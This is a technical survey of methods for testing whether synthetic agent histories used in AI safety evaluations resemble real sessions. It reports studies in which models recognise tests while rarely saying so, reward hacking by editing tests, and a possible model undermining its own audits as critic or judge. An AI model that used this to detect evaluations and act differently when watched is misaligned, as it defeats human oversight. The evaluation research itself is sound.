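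The tester should also compare the raw requests that reach the model, since a transcript viewer may hide differences between them. The tester should remove any tag or identifier that appears only in the synthetic requests, add any field that appears only in the real ones, and run the test again.

Reports should give detection and resistance separately, along with the exact question used to measure detection and the rate of false reports on untouched histories. That rate matters most when a tester changes the instructions. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance about possible insertions, both detection and resistance rose. But in the test with complete earlier turns, the model also departed from its untouched answers more often, 12% of the time instead of 1%.

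## Separating the effect of length from the effect of synthetic content

A tester who compares a long synthetic history with a short real one changes several things at once. Suppose a coding agent asks permission before deleting a file in 80% of real ten-message sessions but only 60% of synthetic 80,000-token sessions. The drop could come from the length, the larger number of turns, the coding work, a compaction summary, or something artificial in the text. Only artificial text would be a fault in the synthetic state, since a real session of that length would share the other features.

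### Controls for length and content

The tester can separate these causes by asking the same question after several different histories of the same length.

| History before the question | What it shares with the original session | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Length-matched filler | Length and turn structure | Meaningful content |
| Shuffled real text | Length and most of the words | The order of events |
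| Unrelated real session | Length and coherent agent work | The particular task |
| Original session | Everything | Nothing |

Suppose the agent asks permission in 80% of cases after short sessions, 76% after filler, 57% after shuffled text, 56% after an unrelated session and 55% after the original. Length and turn structure then account for 4 points of the drop from 80%, and meaningful content accounts for another 21. The particular task hardly matters, since the rates after the unrelated session and the original are almost the same. After the synthetic sessions, the agent asks permission in 60% of cases, which is 5 points higher than after the original, whereas the comparison with short sessions had suggested a 20-point drop.

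To test compaction, the tester compares the same session just before and just after the summary replaces the conversation. Testers should match length in tokens, because nonsense text can split into more tokens than ordinary text with the same number of characters.

### Filler can affect a model too

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) used a simulated trading task in which the agent's main goal was to hold low-emission stocks, but it first spent up to 32 steps pursuing profit. The researchers then measured how far it failed to return to the main goal. In one of two filler tests, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The four models failed much less on nearly every measure, so length alone explained little of the failure.

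In the other version, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's turns and the tool results with random strings. Failures increased with the number of these random turns, perhaps because the models copied the pattern of meaningless replies. The researchers call this result only suggestive, since most of its correlations with the original failures were not significant. Still, filler that imitates a session's turn structure also gives the model examples of an agent writing nonsense.

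The earlier actions in a run can affect what a model does next, even when the task and number of steps stay the same. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in the same trading simulation. When the models took all 30 steps themselves, they kept almost perfectly to their goal of maximizing profit. The researchers then had them continue a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had strayed from that goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally strayed too, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal. All the continuations started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so another run might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

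A model's own history can have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to favor low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch to the new goal. A synthetic history therefore has to match what the agent did as well as how long it worked.

### Asking questions on a copy of a real session

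*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied length-matched controls to real agent sessions. The 57 sessions, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI, came from 29 donors. They ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and most involved software work. Forty-two included at least one compaction, and there were 169 compactions in total.

A question asked during a live session would affect everything after it. The researchers therefore copied each session up to a chosen point, asked the question on the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. They wrote 25 questions about the model itself. The main results use five related to coding, such as one about its favorite programming language. In a new chat, many models reply that they have no personal preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 3 (fully hedged, in the usual assistant style) to 0 (a personal claim with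 no hedging).

The drift gap measures how much less assistant-like the answers are after real text than after filler:

Δ = (1/|P|) Σ [J_filler(p) − J_real(p)]

P is the set of questions, and J is the average score for question p after each kind of history. The filler is Latin-like placeholder text with the same character count and turn structure as the real text.

In one test late in a session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.8, 3.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 1.9 on the five questions after filler, and 1.2, 0.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 after the real text. The scores after filler were higher by an average of 1.18. About half of the total difference comes from the second question, which asks whether the model has ever debugged a really frustrating problem. After a long debugging session, "yes" could be a fair description of the conversation, so part of the gap may reflect a change in the right answer.

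### Results from 23 models

Ding and colleagues compared models at 12 points in one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. On simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models, so real text did not lower scores on every kind of question.

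A model with a small gap may still have been affected. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had less room to fall. The researchers also asked for a single command with no introduction, and across three sessions Opus 4.1's typical response was 7 to 10 times as long after real text as after filler.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the session, so the other 22 models read another model's turns, which can itself change a model's predictions. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.63 on its own session, so the shift does not require another model's text. But the panel doesn't measure how much each of the other models would shift over a session of its own.

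### Which part of the history matters

Ding and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions and found an average gap of 0.165. In a separate comparison, shuffled real text and unrelated real sessions gave scores within 0.02 of those for the original sessions, and the differences were not significant. So for questions about the model itself, the kind of content seems to matter more than the particular history. A synthetic session might produce the same shift if its content resembled real agent work, but the researchers tested no model-written sessions.

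Their figures make doubtful their further conclusion that filler does not produce the shift. Scores after real text were 0.684 below scores with no history, but only 0.200 below scores after filler. Filler therefore lowered the score by about 0.48, roughly 70% of the total drop. The cause could be the filler's length, turn structure or strangeness.

An unrelated session is a worse substitute when the tester cares about the agent's next action. At 25 points in the main session, the researchers asked models for the next tool call and compared it with the recorded one. They supplied either the real preceding text or equally long text from another model's unrelated session. Sonnet 4.6 matched the recorded arguments better after the real text, by 0.324 on their score when the task stayed the same and by 0.024 when it had changed. These figures come from 7 and 10 usable pairs, and neither difference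 is significant on its own. But the real text contained file paths and error messages that the agent needed, so a larger advantage when the task stays the same is plausible.

### Early shifts and compaction

When Ding and colleagues examined the start of the main session more closely, Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one step (a single message from the user or the agent), so that gap was not an effect of a long session. Sonnet 4.6's gap was 0.04 at step 5 and 0.68 at step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. *Drift No More?* (2025), which studied shorter conversations, likewise found that changes in behavior leveled off.

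The main design of *ContextEcho* could not show an effect of growing length because it cut each history to about 30,000 characters, or very roughly 7,500 tokens. The model therefore saw no more text 8,800 steps into a session than it did a few hundred steps in. The researchers also ran a version with uncut histories, in which the gap changed by 0.01 over a session. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18, so the result is consistent with a change as large as the average gap.

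Over the 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.019. This interval lies inside the equivalence margin of ±0.08 that the researchers had set in advance. Compaction does not usually remove the gap, but because the average gap was only 0.165, compaction could still reduce it by as much as 45%.

A tester who repeats this comparison should check the text the model receives after each compaction. A saved transcript may contain both the summary and the messages it replaced, so a window cut from the transcript could include messages the agent could no longer see.

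### Disagreement between judges

The size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on which model scores the answers. When Ding and colleagues had five models from different families judge Sonnet 5's answers, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The lowest estimate implies that real text made the answers more assistant-like, while the highest came from the main judge, Sonnet 4.6. The average over all five judges was 0.037, about 1% of the scale, and the combined estimate from the Sonnet and GPT judges was indistinguishable from zero. The compaction result relies on the main judge's scores for Sonnet 5, so it describes changes in a small effect whose direction the judges disagree on.

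The evidence is stronger for some other models. On 250 answers from Haiku 4.5, the gap was 0.90 with the Sonnet judge and 0.82 with a GPT-5 judge. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in every judge's scores. A program can check whether an answer follows the single-command format, so that request needs no judge. The four Claude models in the original panel followed the format 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real text than after filler. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly in both conditions, so a tester would need a harder task to detect a shift in them.

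### How activations change over a conversation

The studies described so far measured what models wrote. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured activations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as each model answered questions normally and while playing up to 275 characters, such as a bard or a ghost. They built the axis by subtracting the average activations for the characters from the average for normal answers, the same method used for a simple test-awareness probe. A new reply's position along the axis shows how closely its activations resemble those of the normal assistant.

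The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The models stayed close to their normal position in coding and writing conversations but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Because the conversations had the same maximum length in every domain, the number of turns alone can't explain the difference.

Lu and colleagues found that the text of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. This suggests that the last few messages of a synthetic history need particular care. It doesn't show that the earlier conversation is irrelevant, because the user's message may itself depend on it.

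Ding and colleagues found that a short insertion can also change written answers. The average score after real text was 1.54 with no insertion and 2.00 with a short exchange about unit conversions. They placed this exchange either just before the question or up to about 100 messages earlier, and the 2.00 averages both positions. A reminder that the assistant has no aesthetic preferences, followed by a formatting example, raised the score to 2.91, though the reminder partly reveals the expected answer.

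The influence of the latest message may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about coding. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models wrote ordinary coding replies, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted coding sessions with personal questions. A model could stay near its normal position while writing code and still answer a personal question differently afterward.

The users in *The Assistant Axis* were simulated, so its conversations were synthetic. Lu and colleagues used three different models as users and had people check the transcripts, but they acknowledge that real conversations may differ. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users varied less than real people, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users also tended to leave out the communication problems that real users introduce.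 The average movement in therapy-like conversations could therefore be larger or smaller with real users.

### Matching activations without matching behavior

In an appendix, Ding and colleagues tested whether moving activations back toward the assistant would restore the usual answers. They used Qwen 3 32B, for which Lu and colleagues had released an axis. While the model wrote, they added a vector to its layer 32 activations at every token. They tried doses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where a dose of 1 was meant to cancel the difference between the activations after real text and those with no history.

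As the dose increased, the activations moved back along the axis as intended, but the answers did not become more assistant-like, and their average score fell by 0.24. The fall is weak evidence because the test used only four doses and didn't check whether the altered model still wrote fluently. But the lack of recovery means that a synthetic state could match a real one along this axis and still lead to different answers. The test covers one direction, one layer and one model, so it doesn't rule out a closer link between activations and answers in other directions, layers or models.

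### Replayed and self-written versions of a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared activations after a replayed conversation with those after a version the model had helped write. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences. The total is positive if the probe separates the answers correctly overall and negative if it has them reversed.

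Researchers replayed a published conversation in which another model discussed its own consciousness. The total score for questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, went from positive before the conversation to negative by the end. The scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

Lampinen and colleagues then sent Gemma nearly the same user messages and let it write its own replies. The scores for this property reversed much as they had with the replay of another model's conversation. A science-fiction story with similar content, about a conscious language model, had a much smaller effect, even though the model in the story had the same name as the one under test.

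The comparison covers only one short conversation and one probe, so the activations could still have differed in other ways, as they do in the experiments on a model's own and foreign turns. Because of the reversal, a probe score that indicates one thing at the start of a session may indicate the opposite later. A tester who uses a probe should therefore check it on labeled examples placed at the same late point.

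### Probes that fail on long inputs

A probe can also fail because of how it combines scores from many tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on shorter prompts and tested them on long ones, including ordinary prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

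| Probe design | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

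As with distance scores, averaging over a long input dilutes a short signal, while taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely as the input gets longer. If each ordinary token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt would raise one 59% of the time.

The windowed design reduces both problems. It takes a weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest one, so a single stray token is less likely to trigger it. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

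A probe for test awareness could fail in the same ways. Comparing real and synthetic sessions of equal length keeps length from creating a false gap between them, but it doesn't make the probe sensitive enough. The tester also needs to insert a known cue into some long sessions and confirm that the probe detects it.

Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories, so the amount of code increased along with the length. Some of the errors may therefore come from the code rather than the length, and real long sessions could have different false-alarm rates.

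### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared one model's activations on long real sessions and on synthetic sessions matched for length, task and turn structure. Lampinen and colleagues came closest, but they used a single short conversation. Ding and colleagues used long real sessions but no model-written ones, and mainly compared answers.

A tester could make this comparison using the *ContextEcho* sessions and an open-weight model such as Qwen3-32B, which had a positive drift gap in all 57 of them. For each real session, the tester would write a synthetic one with the same token count, the same sequence of message types and a compaction at the same point. The tester would then measure how far the model's activations on the synthetic session are from those on the original, and do the same for filler and for unrelated real sessions. If the average distance were 0.40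 for filler, 0.10 for unrelated real sessions and 0.09 for synthetic ones, the synthetic sessions would be about as close to the originals as other real sessions are, and length alone could not explain their closeness. But Qwen did not write the *ContextEcho* sessions, so the tester would need to collect new ones to learn whether the result holds for a model's own work.

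## Asking a model to tell synthetic transcripts from real ones

A tester with only API access to a model cannot compare activations, but can still check whether the model can tell synthetic histories from real ones. The tester can look for remarks about being tested, ask the model to rate one transcript, or show it a synthetic transcript next to a real one and make it choose. All three methods measure recognition, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it are separate.

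### Remarks about being tested

Testers usually measure stated evaluation awareness as the share of sessions in which a model mentions, in its reasoning or answers, that it may be in a test. This takes little extra work because another model can search transcripts the testers already have.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, used a tool built on Petri, an open-source program in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor writes the system prompt, the user's messages and the result of every tool call. In these audits, the target worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases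 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. Mentioning a test also doesn't show a settled belief, since the models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

A lack of remarks about being tested is even harder to interpret. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think tank article, the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognizing evaluations.

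The count also depends on which model searches the transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a person score stated awareness in 65 transcripts that at least one judge model had flagged. The average score from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the person's scores. For the older GPT-5.4, the correlation was at most 0.25.

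Models also sometimes mention a test when the conversation is real. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that two Claude models did so in about 1% of their responses to the opening messages of real but harmful chats. The tester should therefore compare the rate of such remarks in synthetic sessions with the rate in similar real ones, not with zero.

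### Rating one transcript

Asking a model to rate a transcript can show that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't mention this unprompted. Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Its ratings clustered around a few values, and it sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests, so a low rating alone doesn't show that a synthetic session differs from real ones. The tester also needs the model's ratings of real sessions, and has to compare the two sets, for example with AUROC.

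In that test the judge read the transcript as a document. Souly and colleagues instead loaded each transcript into the model's context as its own history, then asked whether the preceding interaction was an evaluation. This is closer to what the tester wants to know, because the model is in the state under study. But the question brings up testing, so the model may recognize an evaluation when asked that it would not notice while working.

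### The realism win rate

In a forced choice between one synthetic and one real transcript, the realism win rate is:

R = (pairs in which the judge picks the synthetic transcript) / (all pairs)

Every pair contains exactly one real transcript, so the judge is wrong exactly when it picks the synthetic one as real. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − R, where R is the realism win rate. Suppose a tester pairs each of 20 synthetic transcripts with each of 25 real ones and shows the judge every pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 comparisons. If the judge picks the synthetic transcript in 200 of them, R is 20% and the judge's accuracy is 80%.

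A score of 50% means that this judge, with this prompt and these real transcripts, did no better than guessing. Another judge might be able to separate the two sets. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 judge the same audits, one model detected them far better than the other. A judge that always picked the second transcript would also score exactly 50% if the tester showed each pair in both orders.

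A realism win rate far above 50% also shows that the judge can distinguish synthetic transcripts from real ones. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the target and the judge. Its realism win rate was 66% for ordinary Petri audits and rose to 83% after the researchers made the audits more realistic, so its accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. Reversing every answer would make Haiku right 66% of the time before the change and 83% after it. Haiku therefore separated the two sets more reliably after the change, though it usually mislabeled them. The synthetic transcripts may have matched Haiku's idea of real use better than the real ones did. If the goal is to match real sessions, the rate moved in the wrong direction, from 16 to 33 percentage points above 50%.

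### Adding real prompts, tools and code

A Petri auditor normally invents everything the target sees. Kissane and colleagues gave it a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, and used the realism win rate to test whether this made the audits more realistic. The audits tested for reward hacking, which here meant changing a test so that it passes instead of fixing the code. In each of five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug without editing the tests, and no correct code could pass one of those tests.

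Sonnet 4.5 compared each of 10 audits per scenario with real Claude Code sessions. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, so the judge's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 67.2%. The target's cheating rate did not change significantly.

The judge's reasoning suggests why the library helped. For one scenario, the researchers counted the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified an audit. With the library, the judge cited overly clean material far less often, and unrealistic users or artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger environment gives the auditor more to keep track of. Such inconsistencies could matter more in a long synthetic history, where every tool result has to agree with hundreds of earlier ones.

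### Task realism and environment realism

A judge can identify a synthetic session by what the user asks for or by how the simulated world responds. Souly and colleagues call these task-driven and environment-driven awareness. An agent that finds a chance to escape its servers may suspect a test even if every file and error message is real. An agent fixing an ordinary bug may suspect a test if a tool returns output that the real tool could not produce.

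When Kissane and colleagues simulated an agent that learns it will soon be shut down, the task itself limited how realistic the simulation could be. The realism win rate was near zero even with the library of real materials. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

Souly and colleagues re-created real tasks to isolate the environment. They took logs of their institute's Claude Code sessions, had a model summarize the task in each one, and had the auditor simulate a new session with that task. They also gave the auditor a fixed system prompt and set of tools, based on a study of the requests that Claude Code sends. Because the real and simulated sessions had the same mix of tasks, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the environment.

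The models tested could barely tell these re-creations from the originals. Most did worse than chance, and the best, pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All of them could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were higher than in the real sessions.

The near-chance result is harder to interpret because Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assistant's turns in all the real sessions, while each judge wrote them in the re-creations it judged. Any judge other than Sonnet 4.5 was therefore comparing its own writing with another model's, which could have biased its choices in either direction. Kissane and colleagues found little sign of such an effect when they varied which model wrote the transcripts, but they tested only one scenario and two models.

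Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven suspicion isn't always a fault in the test. If the same task would make the model suspicious in real use, a synthetic session that makes it equally suspicious is an accurate copy. But real examples of many dangerous tasks are rare or don't exist, so the tester has little or nothing to compare the synthetic session with.

More realistic individual messages may not make a whole session more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a companion post to the study by Kissane and colleagues, gave the auditor a tool for writing user messages that resembled those in WildChat. The audits tested for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The realism win rate rose from 23% to 47% when the judge was given only the first user message, but did not improve when the judge was given the whole conversation.

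The judge cited unrealistic user behavior in 7% of audits instead of 21%, but it still often cited harmful subject matter and a story that developed too neatly. Harmful subject matter also made it suspect real chats, but a neat story rarely led it to mistake a real chat for a test. A neat story is therefore the better sign of a synthetic conversation, but a tester who checks a long history one message at a time would miss it.

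### Refining each action and using the real harness

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to improve both the auditor's actions and the environment. Their method for the actions, critique refinement, works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target reads the draft and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
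4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

The auditor can repeat steps 2 to 4. In the main experiment, it ran four such chains in parallel at every turn, each with two rounds of criticism. The four winners were then compared in a knockout.

For the environment, the researchers ran the target inside the real harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and adds standing instructions and reminders. They used Claude Code for Claude models, Codex CLI for GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI for Gemini. The auditor still wrote the user's messages and simulated the tool results. (Williams and colleagues also tested whether a model could distinguish simulated tool results from real ones.)

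The table gives realism win rates, with the target as the judge. The refinement columns cover 149 scenarios of many kinds, and the harness columns cover 24 coding scenarios.

| Target | All scenarios, ordinary audit | All scenarios, with refinement | Coding, ordinary audit | Coding, with real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
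| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Refinement helped with every target, but Opus 4.8 still picked out the refined audits 93% of the time. The harness gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using both methods in the coding scenarios gave the highest rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

Criticism improved realism much more than extra drafts did. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 rounds of criticism raised the realism win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight uncriticized drafts barely changed it. The auditor can use a critique to fix a particular fault, but it is likely to repeat its usual mistakes in a new draft.

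These experiments also show that stated awareness can fall much more than recognition. In the version that included Haiku, the auditor used 11 rounds of criticism, and Opus 4.7's average score for stated awareness fell from 0.19 to under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so Opus 4.7 almost stopped mentioning tests but still identified 89% of the audits when asked.

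Refinement can also make an audit look more like ordinary use by removing what the tester wanted to test, such as a dangerous choice. A judge scored how faithfully each audit followed its assigned scenario, and for GPT-5.5 the average fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with refinement, on a scale from 0 to 1. The realism gains remained when the researchers kept only the scenarios that the refined audits followed about as well as the unrefined ones.

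### The gap that remained on matched tasks

Most of these scenarios involved unusual or high-stakes tasks, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also re-created ordinary work. They gave the auditor the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had it simulate what followed. The judge then compared each re-creation with the original session, cut off before the user's second message.

Four rounds of refinement raised the realism win rate by 11 to 26 points, depending on the target, and the real harness raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of the four targets. But for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone raised the rate to 20%. The judges still identified the simulated session more than 80% of the time when both sessions began with the same request, so they could not have relied on a difference in the task.

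Comparing sessions with different tasks made the gap look smaller. When the researchers paired each re-creation with all 50 real sessions, the best single-method rates were 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and 29% for Opus 4.8. Differences between tasks probably made differences in the environment harder for the judge to detect, so pairs matched by task are better for finding faults in the environment.

The result is less favorable than the near-chance accuracy that Souly and colleagues found, but the two studies differed in their judges, real sessions and simulation methods. The later study's judges were newer models and may have been better at the task. A synthetic set that one generation of models can't tell from real transcripts therefore needs to be checked again with the next generation.

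### Order of presentation

The judge's choice can depend on which transcript it reads first. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Achu Menon had Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 compare 10 synthetic transcripts with 10 real ones, showing each pair in both orders and repeating each comparison three times. Both judges were more likely to pick the synthetic transcript as real when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 described one transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

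The remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results. This prevents a tester from getting a high rate by always putting the synthetic transcript second, but it doesn't remove the bias completely. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in 40% of pairs and is always right in the other 60%. The realism win rate is then 40% when the synthetic transcript comes second, 0% when it comes first, and 20% on average. A judge unaffected by order would have produced 0%. Order bias therefore pulls the average toward 50% and can make weak synthetic states look more realistic. The tester should report the rate for each order and how often swapping the order reverses the judge's choice.

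This may explain part of another result in the post. Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone and averaged three ratings. No synthetic transcript scored higher than any real one, which implies a realism win rate of 0%. But when the judges compared pairs, the win rates, averaged over both orders, were 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5 as the judge and 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5. Averaging may account for some of the gap, because it cancels errors in individual ratings, while every mistaken choice between a pair counts toward the win rate.

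Order may also explain a contradiction that Ahlqvist and colleagues found. In tests with Opus 4.7 on the re-created tasks, ordinary audits beat the real sessions 15.8% of the time, slightly more often than audits in the real harness did (13.6%). Yet when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it preferred the ones in the harness 59.2% of the time. The researchers found this contradiction in 13 of 250 individual cases. In all 13, the ordinary audit had beaten the real session in one order and lost in the other, as it would if order had decided the result. A tester should therefore be cautious about ranking two methods by a difference of a few points.

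Ahlqvist and colleagues found that moving the file's system prompt and tool definitions from after the conversation to before it also changed the win rates, especially for Opus 4.7. When they removed the text the harness had added, most of the gains from the harness remained, but Gemini's disappeared. For Gemini, the added text had apparently made the audits look real.

### Calibrating on real pairs

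A model judge can find some kinds of real transcripts more realistic than others. Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other and asked Sonnet 4.5 which one in each pair was real. It chose ordinary Claude Code sessions most often and harmful WildChat conversations least often. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

Pairs of real sessions therefore give the tester a better target than 50%. The tester sets aside some real sessions of the same kind as the synthetic ones and has the judge compare them with the reference set in the same way. Suppose the judge picks real conversations about self-harm as real in only 30% of these comparisons because it associates the subject with tests. Synthetic conversations on the subject that it picks 28% of the time are then about as convincing as real ones, while a rate of 50% would suggest that they lack something that real ones contain.

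The reference sets in these studies are small and narrow. Menon used 10 real transcripts. Kissane and colleagues used sets of 25 and 30, and all the Claude Code sessions came from one researcher. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 40 in their main tests, half of them Claude Code sessions from a pool that four research fellows donated. If a judge always mistakes one of 10 real transcripts for a test, that transcript alone raises a synthetic set's win rate from 0% to 10%.

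Running more comparisons doesn't solve this problem. Comparing each of 50 audits with each of 25 real sessions gives 1,250 results, but they all rely on the same 25 sessions. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester should repeatedly resample whole synthetic transcripts and whole real ones, then recalculate the win rate each time.

Long sessions are especially scarce in this evidence. Ahlqvist and colleagues excluded Claude Code sessions over 70,000 tokens from their main reference set so that both transcripts would fit in Haiku's context window. Menon cut the synthetic transcripts to 75,000 characters. Even a million-token window could not hold two 600,000-token sessions. The tester could show the judge matching excerpts from the end of each session, but the judge might miss contradictions with earlier parts.

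### Using the target as critic and judge

The target is a natural judge because the tester wants to know what that model can recognize. In critique refinement, however, the target also criticizes the drafts and chooses between them, so the auditor may learn to satisfy preferences specific to that model. The final win rate would then overstate how realistic the session is, just as a probe score does after a tester has rewritten prompts to raise it.

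Ahlqvist and colleagues checked for this by swapping judges on the coding audits, so that GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5. Refinement and the real harness still improved on the ordinary audits, and combining them still worked best, although the size of the gains varied with the judge. The gains therefore did not just reflect one model's preferences. But both judges could be wrong about what real use looks like in the same way, which only a comparison with more real sessions would reveal.

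The researchers measured the effect of selection more directly in a different experiment. They let the auditor explore several versions of each conversation with Sonnet 4.6 and kept the one with the highest realism win rate. The selected conversations averaged 25.8% on the comparisons used to select them and 17.6% on real transcripts that had played no part in the selection. Ordinary audits averaged 8.9%, so about half of the apparent gain came from selection.

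A model could also deliberately undermine its own tests by giving bad advice as a critic or hiding what it recognizes as a judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the target's reasoning, but they did not test for it. A tester can reduce the risk by using a different model as the critic and setting aside some real sessions for the final comparison. On ten scenarios where refined audits tended to drift from their instructions, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 as the critic also kept the audits closer to the assigned scenario. Replacing GPT-5.5 as the target or as the model that chose between drafts did not have this effect.

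## Comparing how often behaviors occur after real and simulated prefixes

A model that recognizes a synthetic history may still act as it would after a real one, and a model that notices nothing may act differently. To find out, the tester has to compare what the model does next:

1. Collect a set of real prefixes and a set of synthetic ones, and leave both unchanged from then on.
2. Have the model under test write a new next response to every prefix, with the same settings and tools.
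3. Grade all the responses with one procedure, chosen before anyone sees the results.
4. Compare how often each behavior occurs in the two sets.

Suppose a coding agent skips a required backup after 60 of 1,000 real prefixes and 90 of 1,000 synthetic ones. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 5.3. The agent skips the backup more often after the synthetic prefixes, but the effect could be slight or could nearly double the rate.

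### Prefixes, graders and whole distributions

Sampling several responses to each prefix removes only part of the noise. With n prefixes and k responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is

V/n + W/(nk)

V is the variance of the behavior's probability across prefixes, and W is the average variance of a single response to a given prefix. Suppose half the prefixes produce the behavior 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so V is 0.16 and W is 0.09. With 100 prefixes and one response to each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Ten responses to each prefix lower it to 4.1 points, but spreading those 1,000 responses over 1,000 prefixes lowers it to 1.6 points.

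A grader's mistakes can distort the comparison even when the same grader scores both sets. Suppose the behavior's true rates are 10 and 20 per 100,000 responses, and the grader catches every case but also flags 50 harmless responses per 100,000. The measured rates are then about 60 and 70, so a twofold difference looks like a 17% increase. For rare behaviors, the tester should have people check a sample of the flagged responses from each set.

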